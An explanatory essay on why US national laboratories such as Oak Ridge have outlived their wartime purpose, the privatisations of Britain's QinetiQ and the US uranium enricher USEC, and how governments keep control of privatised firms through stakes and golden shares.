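The American national laboratories are harder to sell than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Investors would buy the two firms on the right terms, but few buyers could use a research reactor. The laboratories are also harder to judge because some of their work is secret, whereas anyone can read the firms' accounts. The US government still owns sites it built during the Second World War to make an atomic bomb, and private organisations run them under contract.

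### How wartime sites became permanent

In 1945 the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, left the U.S. government with reactors, uranium and plutonium plants and research sites. The government was selling its aircraft-engine factories to private firms, but Congress decided to keep the atomic facilities. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the project's property to a new five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Nobody else could own a plant that produced fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), except for research facilities too small to supply a bomb. The Commission also took ownership of all such material in the country and had to compensate existing holders.

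Unlike wartime price control, the 1946 Act had no expiry date, so state ownership would continue until Congress voted to end it.

In 1947 the Commission began calling its sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne near Chicago "national laboratories". Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge from 1955 to 1973, later wrote that the name "more or less ensured immortality". He reasoned that an atomic energy laboratory should close once the problems of atomic energy are solved, while a national laboratory can work on any problem of national importance. His account appears in the foreword to Johnson and Schaffer (1992), a history of the laboratory that Oak Ridge published for its fiftieth anniversary.

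### A government plant with a private operator

The government owns a laboratory's land, buildings and equipment. A contractor, which may be a company, a university or a non-profit body, employs the staff and runs the laboratory day to day. The Department of Energy, which inherited the laboratories in 1977, sets the research goals and enforces safety and security rules. DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* says the government uses contractors to gain access to the skill and experience of American industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) says such centres are meant for long-term needs that existing organisations cannot meet as effectively.

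The government kept the control rights from the start. Under the 1946 Act, a contractor that produced fissionable material could not subcontract any of the work without permission and had to accept frequent inspections.

State control of Oak Ridge has lasted through several changes of contractor because the contractors do not own the plant. Monsanto ran Oak Ridge just after the war, and Union Carbide took over in 1948. Union Carbide announced its withdrawal in 1982, and Martin Marietta replaced it in 1984. The present operator is UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle.

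A national laboratory also has no shareholders to push for its return, a pressure that helped to end state control elsewhere. American carmakers in 1945 wanted the government out of companies that belonged to their shareholders, and investors in Fannie Mae want the same today.

### Why a new mission is cheaper than closure

Reactors, accelerators and trained research teams would sell for very little. A team may be worth even less than the equipment once a laboratory closes, because its members scatter and much of what they knew was how to work together. A buyer might also have to take on decades of radioactive waste.

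Government munitions plants were also hard to sell, but Shiman and Webster found that the number of government-owned defence plants fell slowly after the Korean War. Most ammunition plants can only make ammunition, whereas a laboratory with physicists, engineers and workshops can take up a new subject, so its capabilities may still be useful to its present owner even if they are nearly worthless to a buyer.

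The following figures are invented. A laboratory costs 100 a year to run, and its original task is finished. Closing it would cost 150 in severance pay and clean-up, and its equipment would sell for 10, so closure costs 140. Converting it to a new task would cost 40, and the new work would be worth 80 a year, which is 20 less than the running cost. Over T years, keeping the laboratory therefore costs

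40 + 20T.

Conversion costs less than closure, which costs 140, over any period shorter than five years. Over ten years conversion costs 240, so closure would have saved 100. But Congress votes money a year at a time, and in the first year conversion costs only 60.

A year later, the government has already spent the 40 on conversion. Keeping the laboratory now costs only 20 a year, so closure is the better choice only over more than seven years. Control has become harder to end, although the new work is worth less than it costs. If the new work were worth 110 a year, keeping the laboratory would be the better choice over any period. Whether keeping it open is wasteful therefore depends mostly on the value of the new work, which is the hardest of these numbers to measure.

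Hallonsten and Heinze (2016), in *Preservation of the Laboratory Is Not a Mission*, studied the ten civilian laboratories funded by the Energy Department's science office. None has ever closed, whereas more than half of the federal agencies in Lewis's study did. They found that the laboratories survived through small changes, either adding new work to the old ("layering") or putting existing machines to new uses ("conversion").

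SLAC, a laboratory in California, did both. The government founded it in the early 1960s to study subatomic particles with a long, straight accelerator. From 1972 the accelerator mainly supplied particles to newer machines, and in the 1980s SLAC rebuilt it as part of a collider. In 2009 SLAC began using a third of it again, as part of an X-ray laser. Another SLAC machine, a ring called SPEAR, gave off intense X-rays as a by-product of its physics experiments. Outside scientists attached instruments to it to study materials and biological molecules, and by the early 1990s they were its only users. SLAC no longer runs any particle-physics machines, but nobody ever had to decide whether to close one laboratory and open a different one.

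Congress did stop one large project, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, in 1993. The government had already spent about $2 billion on it, so past spending alone does not protect a project. But the collider was unfinished, so scientists had no working machine to turn to another use.

### Oak Ridge from plutonium to AI

Oak Ridge nearly lost its purpose four years after it opened. Its founders wanted it to develop reactors, but the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers thought a laboratory in the hills of Tennessee could never achieve distinction. In 1947 the Commission made Argonne the only centre for reactor development. One adviser, the physicist I. I. Rabi, tried to persuade Oak Ridge's scientists to move as a group to the new Brookhaven laboratory in New York. Oak Ridge survived with a broader mandate for basic science, and within a decade it was testing an experimental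 reactor for aircraft.

The table uses Johnson and Schaffer for the years up to 1992. The later staff figures come from the local news site Oak Ridge Today and from *Welcome* (Wagner, 2026), a talk by one of the laboratory's associate directors.

| Period | Main additions to its work | Operator | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | Plutonium, then radioisotopes for medicine | University of Chicago, then Monsanto | About 1,500 staff |
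| 1948–60 | Reactors, ecology, fusion | Union Carbide | |
| 1961–71 | Desalination, space, cancer research | Union Carbide | Budget of about $100m by 1971 |
| 1970s | Energy conservation, environmental effects of energy | Union Carbide | |
| 1980s to 1992 | Technology transfer, superconductors, global climate | Martin Marietta from 1984 | About 4,500 staff in 1992 |
| 2000s | Neutron science, supercomputing, national security | UT-Battelle | Close to 4,500 staff around 2012 |
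| 2025–26 | AI | UT-Battelle | More than 7,400 staff; $2.8bn in fiscal 2025 |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's work on AI grew out of machines it already had. In the 1950s it installed ORACLE, then the most powerful computer in the world. By its sixtieth anniversary, the laboratory was adding high-performance computing to its research missions, and it later housed the first exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. In June 2026 Wagner listed a plan to combine AI, supercomputers and quantum computing for open science and national security. The laboratory also wants to design an AI-driven electricity grid, and the technology it licenses most often is AI software for manufacturing. It continues to work on isotopes and nuclear fuel, as it has since the 1940s.

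Oak Ridge is still vulnerable to budget cuts. Hoodline's *Trump Budget Proposes $354M Cut To Oak Ridge Lab* (2026) cites a *Knoxville News Sentinel* report that the White House wanted to cut the laboratory's fiscal 2027 funding by about 16%, from $2.2 billion to $1.86 billion. (Wagner's larger figure for 2025 probably counts money from more sources.) That cut would hurt many programmes, but it would leave the laboratory with far more people and money than it had for most of its history.

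### Attempts to shrink the laboratories

Under President Reagan, a panel led by David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, reviewed the laboratories. Packard alarmed their directors with the remark that Hallonsten and Heinze used as their title, but every laboratory stayed open.

The end of the Cold War brought a more serious challenge. In 1994 the Energy Department asked a task force led by Robert Galvin, the former chief executive of Motorola, to consider the future of ten laboratories, including the three that work on nuclear weapons. The task force's report, *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, 1995), concluded that government ownership and operation of the laboratories "does not work well".

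The task force found the system too large for its work. It blamed inefficient management, spare capacity in weapons design, and politics that had inhibited downsizing. It also thought it unrealistic for laboratories to try to maintain their size by claiming new missions when they had plenty to do in their old ones. Meanwhile, the government had tightened its control. Contractors still formally ran the laboratories, but so many officials audited and instructed them that the task force described the laboratories as virtually government-operated. An appendix gave some forty anecdotes of excessive supervision.

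The task force recommended that Lawrence Livermore in California, which supported only four of the eleven weapon designs then in the American stockpile, hand most of its direct weapons work to the other weapons laboratories over about five years. It did not name any laboratory for closure. Its main proposal was to turn the laboratories into one or more non-profit corporations run by trustees. Federal funding would decline over five years, and the government would buy research as a customer. The laboratories would still have depended on state contracts, since the task force thought they would need strong federal support for many years.

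Not all scientists saw the report as a threat. *Physics Today* reported that it raised hopes for the laboratories because it took up their directors' complaints about the government. The danger came from Congress, where Republicans wanted to abolish the Energy Department. That November, the Heritage Foundation published *How to Close Down the Department of Energy* (Barry, 1995). According to the journalist Steve Sternberg, the department campaigned to save itself by promising to shrink and restructure the laboratories. Within days of the Heritage paper's publication, President Clinton signed a budget that kept the department's funding close to its 1995 level.

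The laboratories did lose funding in the 1990s. In 1996 the economists Cohen and Noll predicted in *The future of the national laboratories* that the laboratories would shrink considerably. But budgets recovered in the 2000s, and Oak Ridge now has about 64% more staff than it had in 1992. Livermore still designs nuclear weapons. The government also put a giant laser for weapons research there. The task force had supported the laser, while noting that putting it at Livermore would strengthen weapons design there.

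Little came of this blunt report, partly because the critics wanted different things. *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes "a mountain of incompatible recommendations" from the many studies of the period. Some reformers wanted the laboratories to help American industry compete, which the Galvin task force opposed. Others wanted new management or to abolish the department altogether. If no reform could win a majority, the old arrangement would continue by default.

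The department was also badly placed to choose between laboratories. The task force found that the department managed them as hundreds of separate projects, each with its own manager. GAO had found that the office responsible for coordination had no authority to settle disputes between programmes. Officials could cancel individual projects, but hardly anyone was in a position to ask whether a whole laboratory was still worth its cost.

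### Home-state support and the case that the laboratories are useful

In 1996 Steven Schiff, a Republican congressman from New Mexico, chaired the House subcommittee on basic research. His state has two of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. Schiff argued that the laboratories would be vulnerable if Congress abolished their department and split them off. He said they could work on problems that private firms could not solve alone. New Mexico would have lost heavily if the laboratories had shrunk, but that interest does not disprove his argument.

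Tennessee has also had powerful political allies. The Oak Ridge anniversary history includes a letter from Vice President Al Gore, a former Tennessee senator. The 1946 Act let the Commission compensate state and local governments for property taxes they lost on its land. A laboratory brings thousands of jobs to one district, while taxpayers everywhere share the cost, so Olson's theory predicts that its defenders will be better organised than its critics. The Galvin task force blamed politics in general terms, without naming legislators or describing how they had stopped a particular cut.

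Supporters explain the laboratories' survival more simply: they last because they do good work. The American Prospect (1992) argued that if they did not exist, the United States would have to create them. GAO's *Alternatives for Clearer Missions and Better Management at the National Laboratories* credits them with vital contributions to defence and civilian science, but also finds that they lacked clear missions. Oak Ridge supplied isotopes for medical diagnosis and helped develop the reactors that by 1992 produced a fifth of American electricity. Several scientists have won Nobel Prizes in chemistry for research that relied on X-ray machines at laboratories such as SLAC.

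Demand has also grown across the wider group of contractor-run federal research centres. Legis1, summarising the Congressional Research Service, puts their share of federally financed research at 17% in fiscal 2024, up from 5% in 1953. The 41 centres received more than $31 billion that year.

This is a good reason for the government to pay for large research facilities that no company would build. It is a weaker explanation for why all ten civilian laboratories are still open. They survived budget cuts in the 1970s and 1990s, and a government free to choose would probably have merged or closed at least one. Their usefulness also depends on how it is measured. *The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development* notes that people call the laboratories "crown jewels" of innovation, but also reports falling numbers of inventions and patents and less engagement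 with private companies. Usefulness and sunk capability probably both matter, since new work is cheaper, and so easier to justify, where a reactor or X-ray source already exists.

### What secrecy adds

Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but atomic information is secret from the start, or "born secret", as lawyers call it. The 1946 Act defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Such data stayed secret unless the Commission decided that publishing it was safe. On its face, the rule covers a physicist who works out part of a bomb design at home without government money.

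The same law made it hard for the work to leave government hands. Nobody could normally see restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated them and the Commission had cleared them, so a company that wanted to buy a secret laboratory would need the government's permission to learn what the laboratory did. Scientists in other industries can take what they know to a competitor or start their own firm, but a weapons scientist who passed on restricted data with reason to believe it would help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, so a private rival had little chance of building a business on such an invention.

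Secrecy also protects poor work from outside judgement. Hallonsten and Heinze left seven laboratories out of their study because so much about them is classified, so the study cannot show whether those laboratories adapted in the same way as the others. The agency that controls a weapons laboratory also decides what outside critics may read about it. Its officials could use a real need for secrecy to hide failures, though this does not prove that they did.

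Governments can still let chosen outsiders examine secret work. Galvin's task force, which included Livermore's first director, Herbert York, received private briefings on nuclear strategy. It could compare Livermore's workload with that of the other weapons laboratories and identify duplication. But secrecy affected its advice, as its members could not agree on whether weapons laboratories should leave federal control at all, given the need for strict controls on weapons design.

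Germany's national research centres, now part of the Helmholtz Association, are wholly civilian, and Hallonsten and Heinze found that none had ever closed either. In the late 1970s and 1980s, officials decided that several nuclear centres had outlived their original purpose and forced them to cut spending and staff, but the centres took up other research. State laboratories can evidently last for decades without military secrecy, so sunk capability seems to be the more general cause. Secrecy probably matters most where someone would otherwise want to buy the work or compete with it.

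### Civilian nuclear power after 1954

Electricity companies did want nuclear technology, and Congress changed the rules to let them have it. The 1946 Act already let the Commission license civilian uses of atomic energy. Once a use became practical, the Commission had to report on it to the president, who would send the report to Congress, and ninety days later the Commission could issue licences. But private firms could not own a large reactor that produced plutonium, as power reactors do, and most of what they needed to know was secret.

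In 1954 the U.S. Congress replaced the Act with a new one, which declared atomic energy "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". Companies could now own power reactors under licence, see some restricted data and patent inventions that had no weapons use. The Commission also released a great deal of information about reactors. Oak Ridge, which had begun as a secret site, displayed a small "swimming pool" reactor at a United Nations conference on peaceful uses of the atom in 1955.

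Secrecy that had seemed essential in 1946 therefore gave way in less than a decade, once Congress wanted a private nuclear industry. Power reactors also had likely buyers, because utilities knew how to sell electricity and could estimate what a plant would earn. Most of Oak Ridge's research has been open for decades too, but nobody could easily make money by owning the laboratory. Private nuclear power seems to have needed customers as well as openness.

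The government gave up ownership of the industry in stages. It owned the nuclear fuel until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. A provision of that law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, preserved the government's authority to regulate nuclear materials and plants. Utilities could therefore own the reactor and its fuel, but they still needed a federal licence to run the reactor. Weapons design stayed secret, and the government did not sell its uranium-enrichment business until 1998.

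## What happened when states sold defence research and uranium enrichment?

Britain turned most of its defence research agency into a company, QinetiQ, and sold shares in it to investors. This went further than the Galvin task force had proposed for the American laboratories. The United States sold its uranium-enrichment business, USEC, in 1998. Both companies did work their governments could not do without, so neither government could end its involvement after the sale.

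### How Britain split its research agency

In the 1990s the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) tested weapons, did research and advised the Ministry of Defence on what to buy. The ministry's research budget fell by over 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998, which made it hard for the agency to keep its range of expertise. In 1997 its chief executive, John Chisholm, put forward five options, and the ministry chose to bring in private investors. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) found that the ministry relied, without checking it, on an analysis by DERA's managers, who could gain personally from a sale. By July 1998 the government had already included an expected £250 million from the deal in its spending plans.

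At first the ministry wanted to sell nearly the whole agency. The US Department of Defense objected, because DERA's work included joint research with foreign laboratories. Allies may hesitate to give a company secrets they would share with a government. The ministry therefore kept about a quarter of the staff, including those who worked on chemical and biological defence, in a new state body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The rest became QinetiQ in July 2001.

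British arms companies had a similar worry. For years they had given DERA technical information as if it were part of the ministry, and now DERA was about to become a competitor. Officials sorted about 148,000 records to decide which QinetiQ could keep. The officials did more than the law required, but the companies complained that they had too little time to check the results.

### The sale to Carlyle and the flotation

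The ministry decided against an immediate flotation because the stock market was weak and QinetiQ had traded for less than a year. In March 2002 it began looking for an investor to develop the company first. It ruled out defence manufacturers because they would have had a conflict of interest. Seven bidders made early offers of £450 million to £600 million, but only two made valid final bids. The only one the ministry found acceptable came from Carlyle, a private equity firm.

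The ministry named Carlyle its preferred bidder in September 2002, at £374 million for the whole business, before it had settled the terms of a 25-year contract for QinetiQ to run the ministry's test ranges. Over the next few months Carlyle negotiated the price down by £55 million.

The ministry was on both sides of that contract. As a customer it wanted a low price, but a lower price would reduce QinetiQ's profits and so the value of the shares the ministry was selling. Carlyle argued that the contract was worth less than its bid had assumed, and the ministry conceded £30 million on that point. The National Audit Office thought the concession poorly justified, partly because the calculation left out the £50 million to £60 million a year that QinetiQ expected to charge for individual tests. The ministry replied that a different approach would not have raised more money.

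In February 2003 Carlyle paid £42 million for 33.8% of the shares, and employees bought another 3.7%. QinetiQ then expanded, mainly by buying American defence companies. When it floated in February 2006, its shares were worth £1.3 billion, compared with £125 million three years earlier. (Of that, £150 million was new money the company had just raised.)

### How ten managers turned £540,000 into £107 million

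The ministry and Carlyle put nine tenths of their investment into preference shares, which paid a fixed 9% a year, and one tenth into ordinary shares, which received any remaining growth. The top ten managers bought only ordinary shares, so they got 4% of those shares while supplying about 0.4% of the money.

Their contracts also gave them extra shares if the investors' stake more than quadrupled in value, which raised their holding to about 9%. At the flotation, each £1 the ten had invested was worth £200, compared with £9 for each £1 from Carlyle or the ministry. Without the extra shares, the managers' stake would still have been worth about £45 million.

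Chisholm and his colleagues were insiders, meaning that they already had influence over the firm when it was privatized, and they helped to shape the scheme. Carlyle first offered staff and managers 10% of the shares, but Chisholm told the ministry that this was low. The final terms allowed up to 20%. Chisholm later told MPs that he had wanted to bring more employees into the scheme (Public Accounts Committee, *Select Committee on Public Accounts Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). The ministry approved the scheme without specialist advice, after modelling at most fivefold growth.

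The National Audit Office concluded that the managers would have delivered the same growth for less. Ross Butler answered in the Spectator that the package was fairly standard for private equity and fairer than most, since every employee could join. He is right that the gains looked unlikely in 2003, when many staff declined to invest. But his comparison with ordinary deals is imperfect, because these managers had also recommended bringing in private investors.

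### What the ministry kept

The ministry's special share in QinetiQ, a kind of golden share, lets it protect assets that matter to British defence and veto any deal that would give someone unacceptable influence over the company. Since the flotation, it can also make an investor with 3% or more of the shares sell them if the holding would harm defence interests.

The special share also protects the impartiality of QinetiQ's advice. The ministry relies on QinetiQ to judge equipment that the company might help to supply. QinetiQ must report each possible conflict of interest and keep the team giving the advice apart from the team working on the bid. If that is not enough and nobody else can give the advice, the ministry can make QinetiQ withdraw its bid. QinetiQ reported more than 310 possible conflicts in five years. The ministry required separate teams in 43% of cases, and QinetiQ dropped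 the commercial work in another 21%.

The ministry also needed the 25-year contract, worth up to £5.6 billion, to keep the firing ranges in working order, because a veto could not do that. Under the old system, everyone who booked a test paid a share of the ranges' fixed costs. This made tests so expensive that customers stayed away, and the ranges went without investment. Now the ministry pays the fixed costs directly, and users pay only for their own tests.

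However, the ministry and QinetiQ renegotiate the price every five years, and from the tenth year QinetiQ can leave if it dislikes the outcome. If no other company can run the ranges, the ministry will be in a weak bargaining position. The ministry also depends on QinetiQ in other areas, and QinetiQ depends on the ministry, which still supplied 57% of its revenue in 2006, mostly through contracts awarded without competition.

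### A uranium company with a diplomatic job

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power stations, or to more than 90% for weapons. In 1992 Congress moved the Energy Department's enrichment business into USEC, a government-owned corporation. A 1996 law allowed a sale only if it would keep USEC viable, its plants open and the domestic fuel supply reliable. Getting the best price was less important than these aims. The flotation in July 1998 raised nearly $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000).

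The new shareholders also acquired a company with a role in arms control. In 1993 Russia had agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads into reactor fuel and sell it to the United States over 20 years. USEC, the only American agent for these purchases, paid Russia for the enrichment and sold the fuel to electricity companies.

GAO's figures show how this duty came to conflict with profit. In 2000 USEC paid Russia about $87 for each unit of enrichment, but the market price had fallen roughly 10% below that. At the market price, USEC would have lost nearly $50 million a year on the 5.5 million units it bought annually. It was still making a profit because it had signed most of its sales contracts when prices were higher, but new contracts would pay less.

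In 1999 USEC considered resigning as agent unless the government paid it $200 million to make up for lower profits. The energy secretary replied that the company's real need "may be much lower, or zero". USEC stayed without the money because it decided that leaving would cost more. Nearly half of the fuel it sold came from Russia, and Government Executive (2001) warned that many of its customers might turn to foreign suppliers if it left.

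The government was poorly prepared to call USEC's bluff. A committee of senior officials had orders to plan for a replacement, but it had no plan in 1999 or a year later. The Energy Department also depended on USEC for information about USEC's costs. Soon after the flotation, the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* argued that the government had put private interests ahead of national security and should take the job back.

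Still, officials told GAO that USEC had done the job satisfactorily, since it accepted the Russian deliveries and paid for them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* also records that the government could block USEC's plans, as it did in 2002 when it refused to let the company import newly made Russian fuel as well. The government argued that USEC should not use its position as agent to win deals closed to the rest of the industry.

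### From plant closure to Centrus

USEC leased two enrichment plants from the Energy Department and had promised the Treasury not to close either before 2005. One of the exceptions to this promise applied if USEC's credit rating fell below investment grade, which happened in February 2000. Four months later USEC announced that it would stop enriching uranium at the plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, because it sold so much Russian fuel that it could not run both plants efficiently.

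The nuclear regulator's powers were of little use here. The law barred it from certifying USEC's plants if that would harm the reliable domestic supply of enriched fuel. But its chairman pointed out that refusing to certify them would also harm the supply, so the regulator took no action. In October 2000 the Energy Department announced that it would spend $630 million, partly to keep the Portsmouth plant ready to restart.

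The government continued to support the company in other ways. Some of the uranium it had given USEC before the sale turned out to contain a radioactive contaminant, and the department paid USEC to clean it up, according to GAO's *U.S. Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2006). The department also gave USEC uranium in 2012 and 2013, partly to help it develop new enrichment technology. It did so because, in its view, international agreements required uranium for American nuclear weapons to be produced with American technology. USEC was the only company using such technology, as GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) explains.

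USEC went bankrupt in 2014, and its successor is called Centrus. In 2015 the Department of Energy (DOE) stopped paying for the company's demonstration plant in Ohio, and Centrus, unable to run it alone, soon announced that it would close the plant. In 2019 the department hired Centrus, without competition, to produce a more highly enriched fuel that many new reactor designs need. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Office of Nuclear Energy's Contract Award to American Centrifuge Operating, LLC* (2025) found that officials appeared to have limited competition inappropriately, and that they knew of the company's financial risks at the time.

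In June 2026 Centrus signed a new federal contract worth $900 million, or up to $1.07 billion with options. According to Power Magazine's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract*, Centrus must build commercial capacity and deliver one tonne of the fuel by March 2032, and the government will pay as Centrus reaches milestones. Centrus will own the new machines but leases the site from the Energy Department.

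Private demand is growing too. Hupp (2026), in *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that by November 2026 Centrus had begun commercial production of the fuel and had $5.4 billion in conditional sales commitments for enrichment.

The government has also begun to pay for alternatives. It gave General Matter and Orano $900 million each for civilian enrichment. Bloomberg Law's *US Awards BWXT $1.5 Billion Sole-Source Enrichment Contract* (2025) reports that it chose BWXT for defence enrichment, again without competition. If these projects succeed, officials will be in a much stronger position than they were in 1999.

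### Who decides after the sale?

| | QinetiQ | USEC |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Carlyle for a minority stake, then stock-market investors | Stock-market investors, all at once |
| Main customer | Ministry of Defence | Electricity companies |
| Secrecy | The state kept the most sensitive work | The company ran the enrichment plants, under limits on foreign control |
| Public duty | Impartial advice and working test ranges | Buying Russian uranium and keeping up domestic supply |
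| Protection for the duty | Special share, conflict rules and a 25-year contract | An agreement that USEC could leave, and a promise with exceptions |

The sale of QinetiQ shifted profits to private owners more than it shifted control. By October 2007 the ministry held only 19% of the shares, but it still chose what defence research to buy, limited who could own the company and could block some of its bids. Private owners gained the most freedom in work for other customers, such as the American acquisitions. This arrangement is close to the outcome politicians prefer in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

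USEC fits less well, because its owners decided to close a plant that Congress had wanted to keep open. The government then paid for the standby capacity. Private owners had gained real power over the business, but the state still carried much of the risk.

In both cases, the state's legal powers were weaker in practice than on paper because it had few alternative suppliers. A government that cannot replace a supplier will hesitate to punish it. The supplier may depend on the government just as much and find it hard to leave, as USEC did when it considered resigning.

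### Would keeping the companies have been better?

The Ministry of Defence (2008) called the QinetiQ sale a success that had raised £800 million and secured the future of 13,000 staff. That sum included the value of the shares the ministry still held. Taxpayers shared in the growth because the ministry kept a majority stake until the flotation, and its return after 2003 was 99% a year, not far below Carlyle's 112%. *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* cited an estimate that a better-run sale would have brought in another £90 million, which the ministry dismissed as "pure speculation".

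QinetiQ also found new income as the research budget shrank. Its turnover had risen 48% since 2003 by the time the Public Accounts Committee reported. But nearly all the growth came from the American acquisitions, and British revenue rose by only 3% between 2003 and 2006. The shares traded below their issue price for much of the first 20 months after the flotation. Getting cheaper or better research had been one of the ministry's main reasons for selling, but the National Audit Office could not tell whether this had happened.

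It is hard to say what continued state ownership would have cost. The research budget was shrinking, so the ministry would have had to cut staff, find other customers for their work or pay for more people than it needed. The test ranges needed £136 million over five years, but the ministry funds that through the contract, so the sale did not remove the cost. The clearest benefit of the sale was access to private money. QinetiQ spent about £350 million on four American companies before it floated, and the Treasury seems very unlikely to have paid for that.

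The best argument for selling USEC is that investors took a large loss that would otherwise have fallen on taxpayers. They paid nearly $1.4 billion for their shares, which had lost over 60% of their value by October 2000. The Russian programme also continued, and had diluted 103 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium by then.

The government probably added to its own later costs by the way it sold USEC. It gave the company about 73 million pounds of natural uranium before the flotation, which made the shares more attractive. USEC then sold growing amounts of it while the price of uranium was falling, whereas a state-owned USEC could have held it back. Under the 1996 law, Russia was supposed to earn part of its income by selling natural uranium too, and when it could not get an acceptable price, it stopped deliveries of the warhead fuel. In 1998 Congress provided $325 million to buy the unsold uranium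 and restart deliveries.

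## How do governments keep control after selling shares?

Governments that sell a firm on the stock market often keep a way to overrule the new owners, as Britain did with its special share in QinetiQ. Bortolotti and Faccio, in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, measured how common this is. They found ownership records for 141 of 205 companies in OECD countries whose shares governments had sold to the public before 1997. For each firm, they worked out who controlled the most votes at the end of 1996 and at the end of 2000. They also obtained 104 firms' sale prospectuses, which had to disclose any special powers the state kept.

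In 2000 the state was still the largest ultimate owner of 42 (29.79%) of the privatized firms that Bortolotti and Faccio studied, down from 34.75% four years earlier. The proportion under government control rises to 62.4% when firms in which a government held a golden share are included.

### Tracing votes through chains of companies

A government may own part of a company through another company, which a list of direct shareholders doesn't show, so Bortolotti and Faccio traced each chain back to its ultimate owner. They used the weakest-link method, which assumes that an owner's share of the votes equals the smallest stake in the chain. If a family holds 50% of firm X, and X holds 30% of firm Y, the family controls 30% of the votes in Y. It has a claim on only 15% of Y's profits, because it gets half of X's share.

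The German airline Lufthansa first brought in private investors in 1966. Thirty years later, the only government that held its shares directly was the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, with 1.77%. But governments also stood behind the other main shareholders:

| Shareholder | Stake in Lufthansa | Government's stake in the shareholder | Votes counted for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 1.77% | (itself a government) | 1.77% |
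| Deutsche Postbank | 1.03% | 100% | 1.03% |
| Deutsche Bahn, the railway | 0.40% | 100% | 0.40% |
| KfW, a development bank | 37.45% | 80% | 37.45% |
| MGL, a listed company | 10.05% | 44.5%, through a bank that Bavaria half owned | 10.05% |
| Total | | | 50.70% |

By this count the state had a majority of the votes. If each holder's share of profits matched its share of votes, the state had a claim to about 35% of Lufthansa's profits.

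It is doubtful that the state controlled MGL's 10.05% of Lufthansa's votes. Dresdner Bank held as much of MGL as the Bavarian bank did, and an association of savings banks owned the other half of the Bavarian bank. Bortolotti and Faccio attribute the same votes to the state, the savings banks and Dresdner's shareholder Allianz, who could not all have controlled them. Without MGL, the state would have 40.65% of the votes and still be the largest shareholder by a wide margin.

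In the 42 firms where the state was the largest owner in 2000, governments directly held 37.14% of the votes on average. Including ownership chains and other control devices raises the average to 52.18%.

### Golden shares, caps and extra votes

One way governments keep control is through dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the government keeps 20 that carry ten votes each while the other 80 carry one each. The government then has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, but only a fifth of the profits.

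An ownership cap stops any other investor from holding more than a set proportion of the shares. A voting cap lets investors buy more but limits the votes they can cast. Either cap can stop another investor from taking control, even if the government has sold all its own shares.

Under a typical British golden share, a company could not change its 15% ownership cap without the government's consent. The government could attend and speak at shareholder meetings but not vote. France kept wider powers. At the defence company Thomson-CSF, now Thales, the government's representative could veto any board resolution. In some Turkish firms, the state's powers extended to everyday management.

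Bortolotti and Faccio count a firm as having a golden share if it has any one of a long list of provisions. A rule that the headquarters must stay in the country is enough, even though it leaves nearly every decision to private owners. Only about 39% of the firms with a prospectus gave the state special powers such as a veto or a right to appoint directors.

Some of the powers had probably also expired by 2000. Bortolotti and Faccio list Southern Electric among the British companies with a golden share, but the government had given up its golden shares in all the regional electricity companies in 1995, according to *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a report by the economics consultancy Oxera. Bortolotti and Faccio also make an error in the other direction, because they assume that firms with no available prospectus had no golden share. Governments kept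 some formal hold on most of these firms, but the proportion of firms over which they had decisive power was probably well below 62.4%.

### Which governments keep control?

Governments in common-law countries, such as Britain, Canada and Australia, mostly kept golden shares. Those in civil-law countries, which include Japan and most of continental Europe, more often kept large stakes, as Japan has with Japan Post.

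| | Common law (44 firms) | Civil law (97 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| State is the largest owner, 2000 | 4.6% | 41.2% |
| Firm has a golden share | 86.5% | 49.2% |

Bortolotti and Faccio suggest that the difference comes from investor protection. Civil-law countries tend to give small shareholders weaker legal rights, so investors pay less for shares because a more powerful owner could exploit the firm. A government that dislikes the price keeps more of its shares, and so has less need for a golden share. A government in a common-law country can sell all its shares at a good price, but needs a golden share if it still wants a say in the firm. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that governments want to raise as much money as possible, and Bortolotti and Faccio do not test it directly. When they combined the two methods of control, they found no link between a country's legal tradition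 and how often its government kept control.

Politics mattered more. Governments kept control more often in countries with proportional elections, where each party's share of seats is close to its share of votes. Such elections tend to produce coalitions, in which more parties can block a full sale. Control was also more common where the central government did not share its powers over taxes, spending or regulation with states or provinces. In theory, a government that shares these powers can more credibly promise to leave markets alone.

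Left-wing governments tended to keep larger stakes, but that link disappeared once golden shares were included. Public debt had no clear relation to how much control a government kept, which is some evidence that budget strain does not make governments give up control, even if it makes them sell shares. Bortolotti and Faccio warn against treating any of these correlations as causes.

### What newer figures show

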